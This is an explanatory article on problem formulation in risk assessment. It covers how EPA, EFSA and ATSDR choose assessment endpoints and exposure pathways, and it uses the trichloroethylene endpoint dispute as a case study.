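# Problem formulation in risk assessment: how the choice of harms and exposure pathways decides what gets evaluated

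## What problem formulation is and what it decides

Problem formulation is the first step of a risk assessment. In this step, people set the scope of the assessment by deciding which harms and uses to consider, the routes by which those harms could arrive, who or what might suffer them, and which methods to use. The term comes from US environmental regulation, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its scientific advisers developed the idea from the early 1990s, mainly for chemicals, pesticides and polluted sites.

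A pesticide case shows how an assessment can leave out an important harm. In 1991 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sponsored a workshop on ecological risk. One of its six case studies described how regulators decided whether to register a farm pesticide. Assessors compared the dose that killed or impaired standard test birds with the exposure they expected from a typical application, and a risk manager ruled on the pesticide from that comparison. Both numbers could have been accurate, but nobody had tried to work out whether wild bird populations would survive, how far other species differed from the test birds, or how much of the landscape the spraying would reach. Most people would probably have had a decline in wild birds in mind, and the manager could not have told from the result that the assessment had left it out.

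### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the capacity of something to do harm. Exposure is contact over a period of time between that thing and whoever or whatever it could harm. Risk is the chance that a particular harm will follow under particular conditions of exposure. Solvent in a sealed drum is hazardous, but there is almost no exposure to it, so the risk is small until someone opens the drum.

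The simplest number that joins the two is the hazard quotient, the estimated exposure divided by the exposure judged safe. A result above 1 signals concern. Suppose a child takes in 2 milligrams of a chemical a day from drinking water, and toxicologists judge 10 milligrams a day to be safe:

hazard quotient = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2

This is a ratio, not a probability, so 0.2 does not mean a one-in-five chance of illness. It also depends on which exposures are counted in the numerator. If the same child takes in another 9 milligrams a day from food, the total is 11 milligrams and the quotient is 1.1. An assessor whose scope covered only water would still report 0.2, and the arithmetic would be correct.

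### The four steps of 1983

Most US agencies still follow a risk assessment scheme that is older than problem formulation. It comes from a report known as the Red Book, which a National Research Council committee published in 1983. The report's opening analysis, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, divided the work into four steps.

1. Hazard identification: assessors ask whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of some health condition, such as cancer or birth defects. They draw on studies of exposed people, animal tests, laboratory tests on cells and likeness to known hazards. If they find no harmful effect, the assessment may stop here.
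2. Dose-response assessment: they estimate how the incidence of the harm changes with the dose. This usually means extrapolating from animals to people and from high doses to low ones. The largest animal study on record at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks as low as 1 in 100,000.
3. Exposure assessment: they measure or estimate how intensely, how often and for how long people meet the agent, and which people do. The same solvent gives a much higher exposure in a small, badly ventilated room than outdoors.
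4. Risk characterization: they combine the second and third steps to estimate how much harm will occur, and describe the uncertainties they have accumulated along the way.

The committee also separated risk assessment from risk management, which means deciding what to do about a risk and involves considering politics, cost and engineering as well as science.

None of the four steps is to choose the question. This omission mattered little for the committee's purposes. Congress had singled out cancer in the committee's mandate, and the committee defined risk assessment as a study of harm to human health, so an assessor had comparatively little left to formulate.

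### Why ecological assessors put a step in front

Ecologists had no such default. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*, published in 1993, tested the Red Book scheme against the workshop's six cases, which included spotted owls, fishing on Georges Bank and the introduction of foreign species as well as chemicals. Most of the cases fitted reasonably well, but the scheme had problems at its beginning and end.

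At the final step, ecologists had no equivalent of the lifetime cancer risk that health assessors could give decision-makers. Only the Georges Bank study quantified its risks in a form that could be compared with benefits. The first step, hazard identification, had expanded. Before asking whether an agent did harm, assessors had to choose the species or ecosystem of interest, the boundary of the study area and the kind of laboratory or field data to use. The National Academies committee observed that these decisions reflect management considerations as well as scientific ones. For example, toxicology can show that a chemical kills trout at a certain dose, but not whether the assessment should focus on trout.

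EPA gave problem formulation a formal place in its *Framework for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1992), as interest grew in habitat loss, acid deposition, climate change and the ecological effects of pesticides. It replaced that document with its *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998), which set out a planning discussion followed by three phases: problem formulation, analysis and risk characterization. EPA moved in this direction because, when it reviewed its own ecological case studies, it kept finding assessments that lacked clear goals, had endpoints too vague to measure, or showed a "failure to identify important risks".

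Health assessors were slower to adopt problem formulation, although EPA's 1989 guidance on toxic waste sites already had a few pages on planning. In *Science and Decisions* (2009), a National Research Council committee saw no reason to change the four steps of risk assessment, but it wanted assessors to begin them only after someone had considered the options for managing the problem and then posed the questions. The report's chapter "The Design of Risk Assessments" found that practice was inconsistent. EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, for instance, included neither planning nor problem formulation.

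That chapter also explains why scope matters for human health. Assessors had traditionally followed one chemical along one pathway to one harmful effect, and the committee wrote that any limit on scope is a simplification that assessors must recognise and justify. In its example, people are worried about a contaminant in both food and water. A simpler study of both may serve them better than an elaborate study of the water with a cursory look at the food, unless the assessors have strong grounds for dismissing the food.

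A fair objection to problem formulation is that planning takes time. By 2009 many EPA assessments were taking 10 to 20 years, and people remain exposed while they wait. The National Academies committee acknowledged the danger of delay but judged that planning was usually worth the time. It cited a case in which an early review showed that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary. The support for the committee's judgement comes largely from EPA's own documents, so it is suggestive at best. Still, the case illustrates that problem formulation is partly meant to cut unnecessary work, so a narrow scope can be a good one.

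EPA accepted the advice for human health in its *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment to Inform Decision Making* (2014), which grew out of a 2010 meeting of about 120 of its assessors and decision-makers. Its nonbinding *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025) cover combined risks from several chemicals or other stressors. Assessors have traditionally started with a chemical and asked what it does, but in a cumulative assessment they may start with an illness in a community and ask what could be causing it. This can bring in causes that an assessment of a single chemical would miss.

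### Planning and problem formulation

EPA and its advisers treat planning and problem formulation as separate activities, though the two overlap in time and either can lead people to revisit the other. In planning, the parties settle which decision the assessment will support, and in problem formulation they settle what the assessors will analyse to support it. The National Academies committee described planning as mainly a conversation between decision-makers and stakeholders, with assessors in support, and problem formulation as a more technical conversation between decision-makers and assessors.

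Waquoit Bay, a small estuary on Cape Cod that was losing its eelgrass, fish and shellfish, shows how a general goal becomes a list of things to assess. The goal came from public meetings, the existing aims of local organisations, and state and federal rules. It was to restore water quality and habitat so that the bay could support healthy fish and shellfish, and to reverse the decline of the watershed. According to EPA, the assessment team turned this goal into ten objectives, such as preventing toxic contamination and bringing back a scallop population. From these it chose eight things to assess, including the area and patch size of the eelgrass beds, which ecologists can measure in the field.

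Planners can make large exclusions before the technical work begins. The National Academies chapter reproduces an example planning statement that EPA wrote for an invented refinery. The assessors are to estimate the long-term risk from breathing the refinery's emissions for people living within 50 kilometres. The statement ends: "Noninhalation pathways will not be assessed for either human or ecological receptors." Receptors are the people, animals or plants that an exposure reaches. That sentence excludes soil, water and home-grown food, as well as wildlife. The statement gives no reason, though the committee thought such a statement should explain what the assessment will include and exclude. Anyone who wants to know why a route is missing may have to look in the planning record, since the assessors were only following it.

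### The three products

Under the 1998 guidelines, problem formulation yields three products.

An assessment endpoint names the thing to be protected and the property of it that could be harmed. "Salmon reproduction" is much closer to an endpoint than "the environment" or "sustainability", neither of which is one. EPA says "sustainability" does not meet its criteria. Assessors choose endpoints partly for their ecological importance and partly because the public values them or the law protects them.

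A conceptual model is a diagram with accompanying text that links the sources of a hazard, through the exposure pathways, to those exposed and to the assessment endpoints. It is often the best single place to see the scope, because it can show both the pathways the assessors will evaluate and those they have set aside. The National Academies committee suggested outside peer review of the model for important or controversial assessments.

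The analysis plan matches each part of the conceptual model to a method and a source of data. For example, it covers how the assessors will estimate emissions or which groups of people may be especially sensitive. It also sets the measures of effect, which are what will be measured to represent an endpoint. In the pesticide case, the measure was death or impairment in test birds, and a good plan would at least have described the gap between that measure and what happens to wild birds.

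The 2009 committee counted only two products for human health, the conceptual model and the analysis plan, and included the health effects in the conceptual model. This makes little difference in practice, because someone has to name the harm either way. EPA expects the team to revise all of these products as it learns more.

### Who takes part

The risk manager is the person or body with the authority to act on a risk or require others to act. The manager is often an agency official but can be a group that includes state or tribal governments, companies and landowners. The risk assessor does the scientific work. One trained person may be enough when the method and data are well established, as with a simple quotient, but otherwise a team does the assessment.

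EPA lists separate questions for the manager and the assessor. The manager's questions cover the goals, the decision, the money available and how much uncertainty is tolerable. The assessor's cover the scale of the work, the state of knowledge and the limits of the data. Both lists also cover the choice of harm. The manager has to identify the "ecological values" of concern and the assessor the "critical ecological endpoints", which are presumably nearly the same in many cases.

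This complicates the line the Red Book drew between risk assessment and risk management. EPA insists that planning remain distinct from the science, so that political and social concerns can shape the objectives without biasing the evaluation. That separation is a sensible way to protect the calculation, but it does less to protect the choice of what to calculate, since a manager can still shape the result by leaving a harm out of the assessment. The National Research Council committee knew of the Red Book's concern about interference by managers, and it concluded that involving them early need not lead to interference if agencies take precautions. Keeping managers out of planning would hardly help, because assessors would then have to guess which decision their work was meant to inform.

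The 1998 guidelines list industry among the "interested parties", along with environmental groups, small businesses and landowners, and say it may join the management team where it has the power to reduce the risk. They give no separate role to a company that applies for permission to sell a chemical or pesticide.

The affected public belongs to the same category, but how much say it gets is less settled. In 1998 EPA let risk managers decide how far interested parties would join in problem formulation, and expected those parties mostly to approve and refine it. By 2025 EPA was citing a presidential and congressional commission that had called active stakeholder involvement at this early stage the most critical element of the whole process. The argument for the later view is practical as well as democratic. The 2025 guidelines describe a hypothetical tribe living near two polluting facilities,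 whose members get half their protein from local fish and use the water for steam baths and sweat lodges. An outside assessor working from standard assumptions about diet and drinking water could easily miss both of these exposures.

### Three kinds of narrowing

No assessment covers everything. EPA acknowledged in 1998 that a statute may fix the scope and that data, expertise, time and money constrain every assessment. An assessment is narrowed by request when whoever commissions, applies for or directs it asks a smaller question. It is narrowed by access when assessors cover only what they are allowed or able to see, and by convenience when they cover only what existing tests, data, time and money make easy to measure. The comparison with test birds was probably narrowed by convenience.

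## Assessment endpoints: which harms are chosen

An assessment endpoint has two parts, which EPA calls the entity (the thing to protect) and the attribute (the property at risk). The entity might be a species such as the piping plover, a habitat such as a wet meadow, or a whole lake. The attribute might be the plover's nesting conditions or how nutrients cycle through the lake. EPA's 1998 guidelines require both, because assessors can't tell what to measure from the entity alone. If a pesticide reduced the number of chicks plovers raise without killing the adults, an assessor whose endpoint was only "plovers" could measure adult survival and find no harm.

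### From the law to the laboratory

Legislators usually write protection goals in broad terms, as something to achieve. An assessment endpoint is narrower and neutral. EPA uses words such as "protect" and "restore" only in the goal, and it keeps words that imply a direction of change, such as "loss", out of the endpoint. Sometimes the measure of effect is the same as the endpoint. For example, ecologists can measure the reproductive success of blue jays by counting eggs and fledglings. If the endpoint is the survival of an endangered seed-eating bird, toxicologists test a related seed-eater to avoid poisoning the endangered one.

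EPA's water quality criteria, which are benchmark concentrations for chemicals in rivers and lakes, show the whole sequence.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal in law | Protect the chemical, physical and biological integrity of the nation's waters |
| Programme decision | Protect 99% of individuals in 95% of aquatic species from a chemical's short-term and long-term effects |
| Assessment endpoints | Survival of fish, invertebrates and algae in short exposures; their survival, growth and reproduction in long ones |
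| Measures of effect | The concentration that kills half the test organisms, for at least eight species; the highest long-term concentration with no observed harm, for at least three |

The scope narrows from one step to the next. "Integrity" presumably includes frogs and the plants along the bank, but neither is among the endpoints. The last step also depends on EPA's openly stated assumption that the tested species adequately represent the make-up and sensitivities of a natural community.

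Human toxicologists use a different term, the critical effect, for the harmful effect that appears first as the dose rises. Suppose the same river supplies drinking water, and in rat studies the chemical damages the liver at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day but lowers birth weight at 5. Low birth weight is then the critical effect. To derive a safe dose, toxicologists take the dose linked to that effect, called the point of departure, and divide it by safety factors. Ecologists pick an endpoint largely for its value, before the analysis begins, whereas toxicologists identify the critical effect by comparing study results, so it depends on which effects somebody has studied and which studies the assessors accept.

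### How EPA chooses

EPA gives three criteria for choosing what to protect. Ecological relevance means that losing the entity would affect the rest of the ecosystem, for instance by removing food or habitat. Susceptibility means that the entity is both sensitive to the hazard and likely to be exposed to it. Relevance to management goals means that the public values the entity or the law protects it. EPA considers ecological relevance and susceptibility essential for a scientifically defensible choice. It includes management goals because risk managers are more willing to use an assessment of something people care about.

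The criteria can conflict, but an assessor can often satisfy them all. In one of EPA's examples, a pesticide applied around a lake would kill midges, which few people value but which feed a native fish that anglers prize. EPA recommends making the fishery the endpoint and treating the loss of midges as one way the pesticide harms it.

A popular endpoint can also mislead. Suppose engineers plan a hydroelectric dam on a river where salmon spawn, and the management goal is "fishable" water. Choosing a game fish that thrives in reservoirs as the endpoint would fit the goal and please local anglers. The assessment could then correctly report little risk to that fish from the dam while the salmon disappeared. An endpoint can also be too narrow. Managers have tried to save endangered freshwater mussels by restoring their habitat, but mussel larvae must spend a month attached to the gills of a particular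 species of fish. If that fish is gone, the mussels will die out even in good habitat.

EPA gives ease of measurement a limited role in choosing endpoints. It accepts that endpoints with well-developed test methods may be helpful, and that measuring an endpoint directly removes a source of uncertainty. But its guidelines state that "data availability alone is not an adequate criterion for selection", and that assessors should not choose an endpoint simply because a standard protocol exists. If they cannot measure the endpoint, they should find a surrogate.

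The restriction loosens later, when assessors write the analysis plan. EPA then lets them decide which relationships to pursue partly by the quality and availability of data, so a harm can be selected as an endpoint and still not be analysed. As a safeguard, EPA says assessors should describe what they could not assess, both in the plan and when they characterise the risk. This compromise is reasonable because nobody can analyse data that do not exist, but it works only if the risk manager reads those descriptions.

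### EFSA's specific protection goals

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, genetically modified crops and feed additives for the European Union, also starts from vague law. EU pesticide law requires that a product have no unacceptable effects on the environment, but it does not specify, for example, how many beetle deaths are acceptable. EFSA's Scientific Committee proposed a method for making such goals usable in *Guidance to develop specific protection goals options for environmental risk assessment* (2016).

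Assessors first identify which ecosystem services the product could affect. These are the benefits people get from nature, such as food, flood control or the enjoyment of wildlife. Next, they identify the organisms or habitats that provide each service. For pollination, the honeybee can represent the pollinators likely to be exposed to a pesticide. Finally, they specify the protection along five dimensions: the ecological entity, the attribute, and the magnitude, duration and location of the effect. For honeybees, they might propose that bee populations should shrink by no more than a stated amount, for no more than a stated number of weeks, in and around treated fields.

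The entity and attribute in the European scheme match EPA's definition of an endpoint. The scheme also specifies magnitude, time and place, which commits risk managers in advance to how much harm they will tolerate. EPA sometimes sets a tolerance too, as with the 99% of individuals in the water criteria, but it treats that figure as a programme decision and keeps it out of the endpoint. An advantage of the European scheme is that readers can see the tolerance beside the thing it applies to. EFSA warns that words such as "negligible" and "small" need a definition in each case. For invasive pests, it leaves the tolerance out. Assessors estimate the likely damage, and managers decide afterwards what is acceptable.

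The choice of entity affects which losses are tolerated. If managers protect a population, some individuals may die. If they protect only a process, such as the decay of leaf litter, whole species may decline while other species fill their role, and the process will still look healthy. For pesticides, EU law already requires regulators to act to prevent the deaths of individual vertebrates. For the remaining choices, assessors draw up options and describe the consequences of each, and managers at the European Commission and in the member states choose among them by weighing costs against benefits. EFSA separates the roles because science alone cannot determine how much harm is tolerable.

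EFSA's guidance gives ease of measurement more weight than EPA's does, listing "restrictions on what can be easily measured" among the pragmatic grounds that may justify an option. The pesticide law directs particular attention to effects on biodiversity and non-target species where EFSA-accepted methods for assessing them are available. A harm can therefore be left out because there is no accepted method for assessing it.

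Existing pesticide schemes assume that farmland biodiversity is safe if regulators protect vertebrate populations in and around fields, and invertebrate and plant populations at the field's edge. The schemes don't extend this protection to insects and wild plants inside the crop. The committee wrote that the assumption might not always hold, and that nobody yet knew the cumulative effect of all the products and pests that EFSA assesses one at a time.

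### Trichloroethylene: a change of endpoint

Trichloroethylene (TCE) is a solvent that manufacturers use mostly to make refrigerants and degrease metal. It causes cancer, and EPA also associates it with damage to the liver, kidneys, nerves, immune system and developing heart. The agency could therefore choose among several harms when deciding what level of exposure is unsafe.

In its 2011 assessment of trichloroethylene (TCE), EPA used fetal heart defects as an endpoint because they appeared at much lower doses than most of the other effects. It relied heavily on a 2003 rat study led by Paula Johnson at the University of Arizona, and a group of EPA scientists reaffirmed the choice in 2016. *White House Rewrites EPA Assessment of Chemical Linked to Fetal Heart Damage*, a Reveal investigation published by Truthout, reports that EPA proposed bans on several uses of TCE at the end of 2016, dropped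 them after a change of administration, and started a new evaluation.

By December 20, 2019, EPA staff had a draft of about 700 pages that again used heart defects as the benchmark, and the agency sent it to the White House and other departments for review. Two government scientists, speaking anonymously, told Reveal that the Executive Office of the President then directed EPA to drop that benchmark. They said the directions often came as unsigned email attachments, some with the changes marked in the text. The draft that EPA released on February 21, 2020 used immune effects instead. Mentions of "cardiac toxicity" had fallen from 322 to none, and mentions of "immunosuppression" had risen from 10 to 315.

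EPA published its problem formulation for TCE in June 2018, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024). The harm that determined the numbers changed about 20 months later, so the change could not have appeared in that document.

The new benchmark was less sensitive than the old one, but estimates of the difference depend on what is compared. Truthout reported that the dose that suppressed immunity in the study EPA now relied on was nearly 500 times the dose that caused heart defects in Johnson's rats. A 2022 fact sheet from the University of California, San Francisco, puts the difference at more than 250-fold. Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, put it at about 500-fold for short exposures but about 10-fold for long ones in *Peer reviewers of EPA's TCE report must affirm that the key risk...*. The figure of 500 is therefore a poor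 guide to the risk of working with TCE every day for years.

The change had little effect on which uses the published draft judged to be an unreasonable risk. It still found such a risk in 53 of 54 uses, and the exception, pepper spray, passed because of the new benchmark. The change had a larger effect on how far exposures would have to fall.

EPA's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals, a panel of outside experts, discussed the published draft at a virtual meeting in 2020. Denison wrote that many members initially leaned towards accepting the immune endpoints. His account is fairly credible because he wanted the panel to restore the heart endpoint. These members also expressed serious concern about the reports of political influence. None of them specialised in how the heart develops, which weakens their view on the choice of endpoint.

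EPA completed the evaluation in November 2020, using immune suppression as the endpoint for short exposures and autoimmune disease for long ones. After the administration changed, the senior EPA official Michal Freedhoff told staff in a March 2021 email, quoted by UCSF, that the White House had directed career employees to switch to a less sensitive endpoint. When EPA revised its finding on TCE in January 2023, it stated publicly that it had not relied on heart defects because the previous political leadership had directed it not to. Both statements came from political successors with an interest in the story, but they confirm the main point of the anonymous accounts. EPA did not redo the evaluation, however, and its slides for a public webinar still gave immune toxicity as the basis for its finding of unreasonable risk (EPA, 2023).

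### The dispute over the heart studies

The interference does not settle whether the heart evidence was good enough. Critics, including the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, object mainly that the benchmark dose came from one laboratory's experiment. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell called the Johnson study controversial and disputed the label "political interference".

Critics can also point to a 2019 study in which the biochemist John DeSesso and eight colleagues reported that low doses of TCE caused no heart defects in rats. A trade group for TCE makers paid a laboratory to do the study, which repeated Johnson's experiment, and all nine researchers had financial ties to the chemical industry. DeSesso told Reveal that they would have reported defects if the laboratory had found any. EPA's staff wrote in the internal draft that the study was likely to miss an important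 category of malformation. In the published draft, EPA called it well conducted overall and said that it did not entirely contradict Johnson's. The funding is a good reason to examine the study closely, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

Four academic scientists answered DeSesso with a list of 15 studies, published between 2000 and 2018, that in their view showed TCE to be toxic at low exposures. One of them, Susan Smith, had found high rates of defects in chicken embryos at doses below Johnson's. Another, Ray Runyan, had found that TCE altered the activity of about a third of the genes active in a developing heart. Researchers had also found more heart defects than expected in neighbourhoods with contaminated water or soil. In 2019 a National Academy of Sciences panel said that the Defense Department's exclusion of the Johnson study from its own TCE standard "appears arbitrary".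 The department had not applied the same process to other studies.

Together, this evidence makes it hard to believe that TCE is harmless to the developing heart, but it is less useful for setting a limit on exposure. Researchers studying a contaminated neighbourhood can seldom tell how much TCE each pregnant woman took in, and chicken embryos have no placenta, so the limit still depended heavily on Johnson's rat data. A toxicologist could reasonably accept the hazard but doubt the limit. That doubt would justify describing the limit as uncertain or calculating a second one from another effect, but it is a weaker reason for removing heart defects from the calculation altogether.

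### The exposure limits

In October 2023 EPA proposed to ban TCE and to limit its concentration in workplace air for uses that would continue temporarily. It based the proposed limit of 0.0011 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours, on heart defects after all. It also offered an alternative limit of 0.004 ppm, based on immune toxicity. The alternative is less than four times the first limit, a much smaller gap than 500-fold. According to Gradient (2024), a consultancy, the alternative was based on autoimmune effects, which appear at far lower doses than the immune suppression in the 500-fold comparison.

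According to the Federal Register, EPA's final rule of December 17, 2024 set an interim limit of 0.2 ppm, about 180 times the heart-based limit of 0.0011 ppm and 50 times the immune-based one. Companies had told EPA that they could not reach 0.0011 ppm without keeping workers in supplied-air respirators all day. Standard workplace sampling generally cannot detect TCE below about 0.01 to 0.1 ppm, and a union warned that a limit too low to measure could not be enforced. EPA expected the interim limit to cut typical long-term workplace exposure by 97%. It maintained that the change did not weaken the science behind the 0.0011 ppm limit, and it kept the ban because it did not think workplace controls could remove the risk.

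Ease of measurement therefore helped decide the limit, but openly and without changing the endpoint. This is easier to defend than what happened in 2020, because a reader can see the health-based figure and how far the rule departs from it.

Heart defects had a part in the rule, but the economic analysis again left them out of the monetised benefits. EPA estimated that about 1,160 pregnant workers a year might benefit from a lower risk of these defects, but it did not have a complete estimate of what that was worth. The monetised benefits, about $23 million a year against quantified costs of $64 million, include only avoided cancers. EPA acknowledged that its benefits figure was probably too low as a result.

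Most uses of TCE became illegal by September 15, 2025 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *EPA Extends Postponement of Effective Date of Certain Provisions*). Companies, unions and environmental groups all challenged the rule in court, and while the case continued EPA repeatedly postponed the workplace conditions for exempted uses, such as making battery separators. In February 2026 the federal appeals court dismissed the companies' requests for a stay as premature and refused EPA's request to pause the litigation. EPA then postponed the conditions from May 18, 2026 until the court challenges end (Federal Register, 2026). It has also told the court that it intends to reconsider the rule. As of May 2026, neither of the limits that EPA calculated from a health effect had become binding, and even the interim limit was on hold for exempted uses.

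### The most sensitive endpoint

The argument over TCE concerns a common rule in toxicology that the safe dose should be based on the most sensitive endpoint with adequate support. Protecting people from the effect that appears at the lowest dose should generally protect them from effects that need higher doses. Denison argued that EPA's own guidance and the National Academies supported the rule, and that EPA had broken it.

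EPA's staff relied on this logic in the internal draft, where they expected that addressing the risk of heart defects would address the other risks. The published draft had almost the same sentence, with immune effects in place of heart defects. The logic fails for immune effects because a limit based on a less sensitive effect does not ensure protection against a more sensitive one, and EPA acknowledged in the same draft that heart defects were the most sensitive endpoint for TCE. The published sentence could be right only if the heart evidence deserved to be set aside, and in that case EPA should have argued so directly.

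The rule also has to account for who is exposed and for how long. Denison pointed out that the two endpoints apply to different but overlapping groups, since only pregnant women and their children face the risk of fetal heart defects. US chemicals law requires EPA to consider susceptible groups such as these. The most sensitive effect over a working lifetime may not be the most sensitive after a single exposure, so an assessor may need a separate endpoint for each duration.

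The rule also doesn't specify what counts as adequate support. Requiring such support helps prevent a single faulty experiment from setting a limit for a whole industry, but it also means that whoever judges the evidence can change the limit a great deal by rejecting one study. Assessors have to decide whether one experiment is enough to fix a dose when other research supports only the hazard, how much a later negative result should count, and whether to discount a study for its funding. Reasonable experts will differ on all of these questions, as the 2020 panel and the four academic scientists apparently did.

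The immune endpoint may therefore have been scientifically defensible, but by EPA's account the agency did not choose it on scientific grounds. An assessor who doubts the most sensitive endpoint can at least state the reasons and calculate the result with and without it. EPA came close to this in 2023, when it published a limit for each endpoint and asked for comments on both.

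## Exposure pathways: which routes to harm are chosen

Once assessors have chosen an endpoint, they have to decide which routes to it they will examine. The solvent TCE can harm a fetus only if it gets from a tank or workshop into a pregnant woman. It can reach her through the air she breathes at work, the water she drinks or the vapour that seeps into her house. Each of these is an exposure pathway.

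### The parts of a pathway

The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) is a US agency that assesses health risks to people near polluted sites. Its *Public Health Assessment Guidance Manual* divides an exposure pathway into five parts. The first is a source, such as a leaking tank. The second is the contaminant's release and movement through water, soil, air or the food chain. The third is a place where people can come into contact with it, such as a well or a garden. The fourth is the route by which it enters their bodies. The fifth is the people themselves or, in an ecological assessment, the animals and plants.

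Exposure requires all five parts of a pathway. In *Exposure Pathway Categories*, ATSDR calls a pathway "completed" if every part is present and "eliminated" if at least one is absent and almost certain to stay absent. A pathway is "potential" if assessors can neither confirm a part nor rule it out. Even a completed pathway may do no harm, since harm depends on the dose and duration of exposure.

ATSDR gives the example of a solvent depot that opened in 1983 and soon had several large spills. Three nearby households had drunk from private wells since the 1950s. They first tested the wells in 2015, found TCE, and switched to the public supply in 2020.

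| Period | Missing or uncertain parts | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1983 | No source and no transport | Eliminated |
| 1983–2015 | Nobody knows when the solvent reached the wells | Potential |
| 2015–2020 | None | Completed |
| From 2020 | No point of contact, route or exposed people | Eliminated |

The pathway stays in the "potential" category for 32 years because nobody tested the wells. ATSDR also limits the exercise to drinking water, so the last row doesn't cover solvent vapour that might still rise from the groundwater into the houses.

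A route is only one part of a pathway, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The standards organisation ASTM defines a route as the process by which a contaminant comes into direct contact with an organism. Its examples include swallowing, breathing and uptake through roots and gills. One route can belong to many pathways, as when a family swallows the same contaminant in well water and in home-grown vegetables. A scenario adds details to a pathway, such as an adult drinking two litres of that well water a day for 30 years. A condition of use is a legal category for what people do with a chemical, such as degreasing metal. It can create several pathways, since one degreasing tank can expose a worker to vapour and the neighbours to polluted groundwater.

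### Drawing a conceptual model

A conceptual model puts the pathways on one page. ATSDR illustrates it with a pile of drums at a waste site in *Tips for Conducting the Exposure Pathway Evaluation*. An assessor could build the model like this:

1. Find out what the drums contain and when they could have leaked. ATSDR recommends a timeline of the site's operations, owners, permits and clean-ups.
2. Draw an arrow from the drums to each medium the contents could enter, such as air, soil, groundwater or plants.
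3. Follow each medium to the places where people meet it. Air may drift beyond the fence, and roots may take up contaminants in a vegetable garden.
4. Add the route at each place, which is breathing for the air and eating for the vegetables.
5. Name the people. All the residents breathe the air, but only some of them have gardens.
6. Put each pathway in one of the three categories for the past, the present and the future.

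Local knowledge matters at most of these steps. ATSDR tells assessors to check whether fences are in good repair, whether people use nearby fields or beaches, and what residents report.

The model also helps assessors decide what to look at first. ATSDR describes a closed landfill with houses next to it. If the houses get their water from a reservoir many miles away, assessors can evaluate the groundwater later. If methane in the soil is far above the explosive limit, they must find out immediately whether it is entering the houses. The low priority for groundwater makes sense only while nobody drills a well, and ATSDR treats the lack of any restriction on drilling as a reason to keep considering groundwater as a possible future pathway.

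Assessors evaluating a pesticide start from the product label. EPA explains in its *Technical Overview of Ecological Risk Assessment* that the label defines how farmers use the product, and that assessors select uses that reasonably represent the highest exposures. From a sprayed field, the pesticide might reach a hedge through drift, a pond through runoff and birds through contaminated insects. Selecting uses and pathways keeps the work manageable, but an assessor who considers only spraying can miss other releases, such as the dust from treated seed that reaches bees. EPA also concentrates on the active ingredient and does not routinely evaluate mixtures of active ingredients in its screening assessments.

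### Turning arrows into hypotheses

Each arrow in the diagram represents a claim that one thing leads to another. EPA calls this claim a risk hypothesis, and its pesticide assessors write the hypotheses down alongside the diagram. For the garden near the drums, the hypothesis might be that a chemical leaks into the soil, vegetables absorb it, and people who eat them take in more than the safe dose. Assessors can test each step separately and rule out the pathway if any step doesn't occur.

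Wolt (2009), in *Advancing environmental risk assessment for transgenic biofeedstock crops*, gives the example of maize genetically modified to make a bacterial toxin that kills the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars damage the crop. The toxin is active against moths and butterflies generally, so Wolt and his colleagues asked whether pollen from the maize could harm other species in and around the fields, including the monarch butterfly. This narrowed a broad worry about modified crops to the question of whether one protein could harm one group of insects through pollen.

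Assessors then have to choose which part of the hypothesis to test first. Wolt criticised researchers who drew a logical model of how maize debris might affect stream insects but then focused almost entirely on whether the debris was toxic. He thought that measuring how much toxin got into the water would have shown more readily that harm was unlikely. Starting with exposure often saves work, but assessors need some idea of how little of the substance can do harm.

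### Grounds for leaving an arrow out

The strongest reason to screen out a pathway is that there is no contact. If a site has no wells and nobody can drill one, people cannot drink its groundwater. Turner, Beech and Roda (2018), in *Means and ends of effective global risk assessments for genetic pest management*, use three questions to decide whether a genetically modified insect needs further study: whether the modification is responsible for the hazard or pathway, whether a plausible and observable pathway leads to harm, and whether the potential harm is substantive. The first question is about responsibility rather than risk, since an unmodified insect might do the same damage. Their test case was an olive fly from the company Oxitec, where at least one of them had worked, but they adapted the questions from the Australian gene regulator's.

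Assessors may also leave out a pathway because the dose is negligible. They can deliberately overestimate the exposure, compare it with the hazard, and stop if the risk still looks very low. Under some rules, they consider only exposure. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, the British government said that a veterinary medicine needs no further environmental assessment if exposure is "not extensive". It reasoned that without exposure there is no risk, however toxic the drug. This reasoning holds only when exposure is zero, and regulators can ask for more work if public information points to a risk despite low exposure.

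Assessors may also drop a pathway because something already controls it. ATSDR accepts that a clean-up makes future exposure less likely, but it tells assessors to confirm that the protective measures are in place and will remain until the site meets its health-based goals. Dropping a pathway is more contentious when the control is another law. EPA at first left drinking water out of its evaluation of the solvent 1,4-dioxane for this reason. Exclusions under US chemicals law have been litigated.

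ATSDR requires assessors to check whether the data are good enough and represent every relevant period before they eliminate a pathway, and to explain why they eliminated it. A report that covers more than one pathway must include a table of them. Under EPA's similar 2025 guidelines on cumulative risk, assessors may concentrate on the most important combinations of stressor and pathway, but they keep the others in the conceptual model and report those that lack data as uncertainties in the final risk characterisation. A defensible record therefore includes the excluded pathway, the part that is missing and the evidence for its absence. It would also help to state what would prompt a reassessment, such as a new well.

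### Aggregate exposure and cumulative risk

Even if the model includes every pathway, assessors can understate a risk by judging each pathway separately. Aggregate exposure is the sum of a person's exposures to one stressor from all sources and by all routes. Cumulative risk is the combined risk from several stressors.

Suppose a solvent gives a hazard quotient of 0.4 from drinking water, 0.3 from indoor air and 0.2 from food. The aggregate is 0.9, just below the level of concern. If a second solvent damages the same organ and has a quotient of 0.5, the two together come to:

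0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4

Toxicologists call this sum a hazard index. It assumes that the effects add up, which is a rough approximation, but it can reveal a problem that assessing each solvent alone would miss.

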